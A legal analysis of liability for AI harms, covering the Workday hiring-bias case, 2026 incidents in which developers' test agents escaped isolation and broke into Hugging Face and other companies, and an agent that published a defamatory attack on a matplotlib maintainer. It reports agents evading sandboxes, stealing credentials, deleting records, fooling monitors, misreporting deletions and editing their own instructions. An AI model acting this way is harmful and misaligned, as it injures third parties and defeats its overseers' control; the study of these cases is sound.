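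Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin disagreed, because Workday's AI could take part in a decision without making the final rejection, and a "low" score might count as a denied recommendation. She left the parties to work out which other scores would count. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin thought that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep the victims from hearing about the case.

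Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants had faced a common policy. The immediate effect of meeting that standard was that the applicants would receive notice of the lawsuit.

In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people screened by the AI features of HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin said it could raise that argument later. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) clarified that the collective excluded people who had never applied to an employer using the AI features. In December, Lin approved the plan for notifying applicants, and more than 15,000 people have joined.

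### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had reached that conclusion. On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected the argument, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but Workday can still raise it on appeal after a final judgment.

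A discovery ruling on May 29 may matter more to the outcome. The applicants had asked for data from Workday's bias tests of its own software. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, so attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Strydom notes that the court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. If the tools were scripts, the applicants could search the code for a suspicious rule, but with a machine-learning model they need to compare the results for many people, so being denied data hurts them more.

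On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*. In that 2023 decision, the California Supreme Court made such agents directly liable for their own part in regulated activities. The applicants lived outside California, but Lin allowed their claims because they alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also let one applicant claim that the tools screened out ill people by using signs of illness such as medical leave. She removed two new theories that the applicants had added without permission, including one about how Workday hires its own staff.

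### "None of the decisions"

Workday has argued throughout that employers make the decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse a broader class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to find out whether the employer had delegated anything.

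This is a good argument against trying thousands of claims together, but a weaker one against the theory itself. An employer can truthfully say that a human was in charge whether its recruiter reads every application and ignores the scores or opens only the applications marked "strong". The first recruiter has delegated very little, while the second makes the final choice only from applicants the software rated highly.

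Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. Those people described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from the sheer number of Mobley's rejections, but it does not show that the tools are fair, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected, whichever software the employer used. A proper test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off. According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained does not include age, so their expert has not analysed it.

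Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. So far she has ruled that a software vendor can be an employer's agent under these statutes, and that job applicants can bring the age claim. No higher court has reviewed either ruling, and other judges are free to disagree. Nobody has yet proved that the employers delegated decisions to Workday or that its tools discriminate, and no applicant has won any money.

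### How far the theory reaches

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) presents the case as a preview of how agency law could apply to AI agents. It describes Workday's screening tool as the employers' agent, but Lin's theory makes Workday itself the agent. The case therefore offers other victims a way to hold a provider liable, but it would not help much if the provider were unknown or had no money.

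The theory also depends heavily on statutory wording. Lin could hold Workday to an employer's duties because Congress had included "any agent" in the definition of an employer. She supported that reading with the principle that courts interpret anti-discrimination laws broadly, but that principle would carry less weight under other kinds of statutes. Courts read criminal statutes narrowly, for instance, which helped Perplexity when it argued, much as Workday had, that the customer had acted and the software was only a tool.

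Ordinary agency law would add little to the neighbour's claim in the solvent example. Calling the provider the purchasing firm's agent might help make the firm liable for the provider's carelessness, but it would not make the provider liable for breaching duties that only the firm owed. The provider is liable for its own torts whether or not it is an agent, and the neighbour would still have to show that it had been careless or had supplied a defective product.

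Delegation could matter more when a law imposes duties on people in a particular role, such as landlords or lenders, and those people let a vendor's software choose their tenants or borrowers. If the law also covers their agents, a court could follow Lin's reasoning fairly closely. Otherwise, the victim may have a claim only against the landlord or lender, who can honestly say they do not know how the software chose.

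## AI developers' own agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Workday says that its customers made the hiring decisions, but no customers were involved when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers. The developers were testing their own models, so each was also the operator. The organisations attacked were third parties with no part in the tests.

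The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to find out how dangerous its skills are. Some attacked real targets instead.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

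OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller account. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left messages for one another and searched outside services for answers. They broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and 12 and took login details and a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Most already had the answers they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

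Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data, referring to its own customers. OpenAI also found that the agents used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services.

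OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages. In early July, agents overloaded an internal system until it failed. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the failure did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. The agents were back on the internet by July 8. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, a week after the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems.

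### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and found three incidents the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. Over four runs it obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
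- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic had missed this incident in its first review and had not yet investigated it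 as thoroughly as the others.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests. Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular when it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google had confirmed similar break-ins during tests.

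### Whose intent counts under the CFAA

Hugging Face could avoid the argument that won Perplexity its appeal, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems, not a customer's computer. Proving intent would be a bigger obstacle. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the CFAA's main provision on taking information, to protect people who enter someone else's files by mistake.

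OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into practice targets. The team that noticed the internet access in May knew that agents could get out, but that is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20. American courts disagree about whether a company knows something when its employees each know only part of it. Even if a court combined what OpenAI's employees knew, that would show that the company knew of a risk, not that anyone wanted the intrusion.

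A claimant could try to prove wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring on these tests, but it has described gaps in coverage and poor communication. The case would be much stronger if an email showed that a manager expected a break-in and kept the monitoring off to avoid learning about it.

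The agents write out their reasoning as they work, and one OpenAI agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Prosecutors would have treated the same statement from a human employee almost as a confession, but the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the Ninth Circuit has called even an advanced AI agent a tool.

Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about relying on what a model writes. In July, the company accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it thought it was in a simulation. It later reran the model from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based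 on what the model wrote. This is a problem for proposals, such as Gervais and Nay's, to treat some AI conduct as intentional, because a court might excuse Mythos 5 or condemn it depending on whether the court relied on the model's written reasoning or its behaviour.

Intent is easier to find when someone has written an attack tool. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet and crashed many of them. He had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. Morris did not choose each victim, but he wrote the rules the program used to find them. In the OpenAI case, nobody at the company wrote a rule that directed an agent to Hugging Face.

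A scripted tool can also break into the wrong computer by accident, for example if a security tester mistypes an address and a script meant for a practice machine attacks a stranger's server. The tester didn't intend to enter that server, just as Anthropic didn't intend to enter the systems of the companies its models attacked. The CFAA would therefore treat accidental break-ins by scripted bots and AI agents much the same way.

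AI agents probably make such accidents more likely, because they look for another route when the planned one fails. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and then found the real company online. A script that knew only the simulated machine's address would have reported an error and stopped.

Victims cannot avoid the intent requirement by arguing that the developer built its agent badly, because the CFAA's provision on private suits expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. As of August, no court had decided how to determine intent when an AI program caused the intrusion, according to law firms cited by Independent Tribune.

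### What the developers could have foreseen

Negligence suits these incidents better because it does not require intent. To show that the harm was foreseeable, Hugging Face would have to prove only that a reasonable developer would have expected an agent told to break into computers to break into the wrong one if it could get online. It would not have to prove that OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

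The evidence against OpenAI on foreseeability is strong. By July 10, its agents had reached the internet, taken administrator control of an internal system and caused a failure serious enough to involve the security team. The test is objective, so OpenAI could not defend itself merely by saying that the people in charge had not heard about the events in May. Failing to pass on such a warning might itself be careless. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

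Anthropic has a better argument. Neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the break-ins happened before it stopped its tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A court should therefore judge its precautions almost entirely by what developers knew before the announcement. But an incorrect network setting is an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models, including one that searched for users' login details.

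The January incident complicates Anthropic's position because the later break-ins would have been easy to foresee if the company had noticed it at the time. Anthropic could say it did not know about it, but a claimant could answer that a reasonable developer would have checked the records of a model it had asked to attack computers. The result would depend on how much checking was practical, given the number and length of the test runs.

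Other developers have had much less excuse since July 21, and even less since July 30, when Anthropic urged them to review their own tests. A developer that now runs such a test without checking the internet connection would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable. A developer that carefully isolated its agent might still have a defence if the agent escaped in a way that nobody had anticipated. The Korean news site iNews24, summarising a New York Times report, says legal experts similarly distinguish companies that knew of a risk and did too little from those surprised by their models' behaviour.

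### Protections turned off for testing

A developer has a good reason to turn off some of a model's safeguards during a cybersecurity test. If the model refuses to attack anything, the test shows little about what it could do for someone who got past those safeguards. A court applying the Learned Hand formula would probably accept that precautions that ruin the test are too burdensome, but it would expect the developer to contain the model more carefully.

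Monitoring does not spoil the test in the same way. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents by checking their written reasoning, but it did not monitor these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate would help a claimant, because victims of AI errors can rarely show that a particular precaution would have prevented the harm. But it applies to the monitoring system OpenAI had in late August, after the company had improved it using what it learned from the incident. A court would need to know what the version available in early July would have caught.

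Monitoring might not have stopped Mythos 5. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on that incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to misclassify the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents that Anthropic had examined in depth. A claimant would have a stronger argument about the open internet connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before testing and watched the logs in real time. It also thought that clearer instructions about which systems the model was allowed to attack might have been enough. These precautions seem minor compared with the damage a break-in can do.

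Victims could also sue Irregular over its role, and Anthropic and Meta could argue that Irregular was at fault. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it remains liable for its own failure to check the contractor's work. American courts also make an exception for inherently dangerous work, and a victim could argue that asking an AI agent to hack computers qualifies. The companies could then settle among themselves who ultimately pays.

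OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws in another company's software to escape their isolation. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable amount of testing would have found those flaws. That argument is weaker for July than for May, because by July OpenAI had already seen agents escape.

### What a victim could recover

Hugging Face might recover very little even if it proved that OpenAI was careless. Much of the cost of a break-in goes on investigating it, replacing login details and rebuilding systems. Courts usually treat these as purely financial losses, which negligence law seldom covers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court refused compensation to local businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage.

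Under the CFAA, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data. A company that spends $500,000 cleaning up after a break-in could claim the whole sum from a human hacker who meant to get in. If a developer's carelessness let an AI agent break in, the company might have no CFAA claim because nobody intended the access, and no negligence claim because the loss was purely financial.

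The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted might argue that it suffered property damage, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. Customers whose information the agents exposed could also sue, but they would have to show that the exposure harmed them. Product liability would be hard to apply in most of these cases because the developer was testing a model in-house and had not sold anyone the product that caused the harm.

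In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI. He had praised the two companies' collaboration after the incident, but also told CBS that he feared attacks by AI agents whose creators were not accountable for them.

### Could nobody be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This could happen under the CFAA because the agents did what a human hacker would go to prison for, but apparently without any person intending the intrusion.

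The gap could be wider when a customer uses the agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user may have expected it to join a waiting list, and the agent's provider may never have heard of the gym. In the developers' tests, one company built the agent, gave it the task and decided which protections to turn off, so there is an obvious defendant.

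Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate". But Weil argues that creators may not be liable, so Bessent is assuming the point in dispute.

Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor interviewed by Axios, says courts do not always need to know how an AI system works to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer from that alone that someone was at fault.

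Lior's reasoning would help the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. An agent that is supposed to stay in a simulation should not reach an outside organisation's database, and a basic check would probably have found the open connection. The inference of carelessness is weaker for OpenAI's agents, which exploited unknown flaws, but a claimant could instead rely on the warnings OpenAI missed.

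None of this would help if a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into an outside system. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Congress is considering bills that would make developers liable in more of these cases.

On the facts disclosed so far, Weil's warning is most persuasive about criminal liability. There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was careless, and some that Anthropic was. In a civil case, it may be harder to get a court to compensate the kind of loss a break-in usually causes than to prove carelessness.

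### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, went ahead with the suit because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action.

LASST says OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the same law Amazon had used to sue Perplexity. That act lets the owner of a computer or data sue. LASST owned none of what the agents accessed, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private suits over business practices that break other laws.

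To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff set other projects aside and spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public on the break-in. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Such work counts only if it serves the organisation's existing mission and is separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that LASST exists to respond to such events and did not divert anyone from their normal work.

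LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally", and the California statute also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed. But LASST must still show that OpenAI knew its agents would enter someone else's computer, not only that they had reached the internet. California's new ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy removes one defence, but LASST would still have to prove that knowledge.

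LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, but no damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through AI agents. This ban would do little to prevent another accident, because OpenAI could again say it did not know. The injunction would also prohibit unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover careless testing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling had been reported by early December.

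### State attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. The case appears to be the first by an American state over the break-in, according to a BBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, or interfering with rights shared by the public. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. The usual limits on recovering financial losses in negligence also don't apply, because Bonta is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

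According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes Bonta's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made a transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI developer faced.

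Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done in cases about deceptive statements.

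A coalition of 15 states is seeking information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. More than a dozen attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and on September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

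### Federal and European investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not require proof that anyone intended to hack a computer.

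In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told developers to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests, because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Any fine would go to public funds, and the organisations that the agents broke into would have to bring their own claims.

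## A privately run agent: the matplotlib incident

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which belonged to a known company, the agent in this incident was run by a private individual. In February 2026, it published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Its operator has spoken only anonymously, and several other parties supplied the software and AI models the agent ran on.

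### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. AI tools had flooded the project with poor contributions, so its volunteers began requiring a human who understood the change to be involved in submitting it, according to his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

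An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement anyway. The task was labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026), and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that it was open only to human contributors. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, in which it accused him of prejudice and described the rejection in the language of oppression. Shambaugh says the post also contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

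### What the operator told the agent

The operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The Shamblog reproduced the operator's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives an AI model memory, tools and a schedule so that it can keep working without a person present. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog often about its work.

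The operator supervised the agent lightly, and described sending it replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported complaints about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and did nothing else. The agent kept running for six more days.

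The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to stand its ground when it was right and to champion free speech. It prohibited being obnoxious and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file also invited the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

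Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in (The Shamblog). The research and long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. But he has no record of the operator's private messages, and the operator could have invented the personality file. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it.

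A civil claimant must usually show that their claim is more likely true than not. On Shambaugh's own estimate, he would lose a case that depended on proving the operator ordered the attack. He would do better to accept the operator's account and argue that the operator was still at fault.

### Suing the operator for defamation

In American law, a defamation claim requires a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damage (Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*). Much of the post would fail the first element, because calling someone prejudiced for closing a code request is mostly opinion, which courts protect. Shambaugh would have to identify specific false claims, such as the invented details, and show that they would harm his reputation.

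Publication should be easier to prove, because a person can publish a statement through carelessness as well as on purpose, and this operator had told the agent to set up a blog and post to it. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests that Canadian courts might hold people liable for an agent's defamatory output because they gave the agent certain roles and objectives or failed to add safeguards.

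The fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, and letting an agent write about real people without reading the result could plausibly count. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The operator could argue that Shambaugh had become a public figure in the debate over AI-written code. If a court agreed, an operator who had never read the post would have a good defence.

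That defence would weaken once the agent reported the complaints. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of American case law, people are liable if they deliberately and unreasonably leave up defamatory material that they know is on property they control. If a court extended that rule to a website, liability would depend on whether the operator then learned what the post said. The operator's reply about acting more professionally suggests they had at least a rough idea.

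Damages could be modest. Shambaugh published his own account quickly and later wrote that this had "thankfully worked, for now". He also said he was unusually well prepared because he already understood how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. Someone who lost a job over a similar post would have a much stronger claim.

Before any of this, Shambaugh would need to learn the operator's name. American claimants can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies such as GitHub, the code-sharing site the agent used, to hand over account records. Courts often want evidence of a viable claim first, because the law protects anonymous speech. The records might lead only to a disposable email address, and the time limit for suing over defamation is short. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private to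 avoid a witch hunt.

### The same attack from a script

Suppose the operator had instead written a script that publishes the fixed sentence "[Name] takes bribes from a rival project" whenever a maintainer closes its request, with the maintainer's name filled in.

Whoever wrote that script could not claim not to know what it would say. They chose the accusation before knowing whom it would be about, so they had no basis for believing it. That is strong evidence of actual malice, so Shambaugh could win even if a court treated him as a public figure. If he could find the file containing the sentence, it would also prove who was responsible for the wording.

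The operator gave the AI agent a personality and a place to publish, but the model generated the accusation itself. Shambaugh's case therefore rests on the operator's careless supervision of the agent, which may be enough if he is a private person but not if he is a public figure. If an operator had told an agent to shame anyone who rejected its code, that operator's liability would be much closer to that of a scripted bot's author.

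### How closely an operator must watch

Herbosch notes that an operator's duty of care comes from a relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient, or from a risk of physical harm. Using an AI agent is not enough to create a general duty. Shambaugh had no relationship with the operator and suffered no physical harm, so a separate negligence claim would probably fail. Herbosch's analysis is more useful for deciding whether the operator was careless enough to be liable for defamation.

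The question is whether the operator could reasonably rely on this agent for this job. That covers choosing a suitable agent, supervising it, and deciding whether to keep using it as evidence accumulates. Supervision can mean checking every output, checking only the notable ones, or reviewing overall performance. The Learned Hand test limits how much of this a court would demand.

The operator could have overseen the agent without reading every line of code, which might have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Approving any post that named a real person would have taken a few minutes. The agent was already telling the operator about comments on its work, but the operator told it to stop asking.

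Herbosch would hold well-informed operators to a higher standard, close to strict liability if they understand a tool's limits and choose to rely on it anyway. He would expect less where a system is too complex for anyone to make a fully informed choice. That could help someone running an experimental agent, who can say that nobody knew what it would do. But a person who releases an agent among strangers partly to see what happens has chosen to expose those strangers to that uncertainty too.

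The operator might also say that this attack was unforeseeable. Herbosch thinks that because current AI systems perform specific tasks with recognisable risks, the general category of harm is usually foreseeable, which is enough for negligence. He accepts that this could change as agents become more autonomous. An OpenClaw agent that codes, argues and blogs can already cause harm in many ways, but anyone can foresee that an agent that blogs unsupervised might write something false about a person.

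### What "Agents of Chaos" tested

A court could find evidence of what such agents do in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment with six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail.

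The researchers documented eleven cases of failure and at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The same agent also disabled its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret and reported that it had deleted the secret, although the secret was still in the mailbox. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the email that contained it.

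The last of the eleven cases, which took place after the two weeks, is the most similar to the matplotlib incident. A researcher posing as an agent's owner told the agent that a named man was threatening people and asked it to warn everyone. The agent emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

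The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and another rejected more than 14 variations of a request disguised as an official command. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often agents fail, so their study can't be used to estimate the probability in the Learned Hand formula.

The study gives a claimant good evidence that an outsider can trick an agent into spreading a false accusation, but weaker evidence that an agent will start one itself. Its agents rarely took the initiative, and they tended to ask for instructions even after their owners had told them to act autonomously. The operator of MJ Rathbun could cite that finding in defence.

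The study was still under way when MJ Rathbun began its 59-hour run on the evening of February 10, 2026, so the operator could not have learned from the study's results. Someone who gives a similar agent an unsupervised blog today has both the study and Shambaugh's story as warnings.

### The makers of the software and the model

Shambaugh could argue that OpenClaw's design was careless because its developers let an agent publish without approval and edit its own personality file. But product liability covers injury and property damage, not damage to reputation. A negligence claim against the developers would face the same problem as one against the operator, and the developers could also argue that they gave away a general-purpose program that the operator configured.

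Even identifying the model's provider would be hard. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh would have to find out which model wrote the post, and probably only the operator or the providers have that information.

The main American precedent favours providers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Tedone considers the grounds fairly conventional in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). Riehl, the only person who received the false statement, was sceptical of it, and Walters admitted that it had not harmed him and could not prove actual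 malice. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* cautions that this is one trial court's view of unusual facts. But Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) finds that other early suits against OpenAI, Google and Meta are struggling too, especially where the company displayed disclaimers or the claimant could not prove harm.

The attack on Shambaugh reached the public, and its readers never saw a warning from the company that made the model, so two of the defences that helped OpenAI are unavailable here. But a model provider is less involved in publication when it returns text to a program on someone else's machine and that program posts it. A court could reasonably see the operator as the publisher and the provider as a supplier.

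Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, probably covers GitHub. Bloomberg Government notes that the law may not cover an AI company if a court regards the AI's output as the company's own product.

### Dividing liability by how user and agent interacted

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts examine the log of what the user and the agent did and classify the step that caused the harm. If the user controlled each step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user is then generally not liable for means they neither controlled nor knowingly approved, and responsibility shifts towards the developer or whoever deployed the agent without limits.

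A third possibility is "autonomous drift", where the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, so the user escapes liability and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. (Where a person follows an AI system's advice, Yao applies the rules for professionals who rely on a consultant.)

In Yao's analysis of the matplotlib incident, the operator legitimately delegated coding and blogging, but the agent drifted when it turned criticism into a personal attack, which it then published without confirmation. The operator's share of liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer might bear primary liability for allowing the agent to publish without review.

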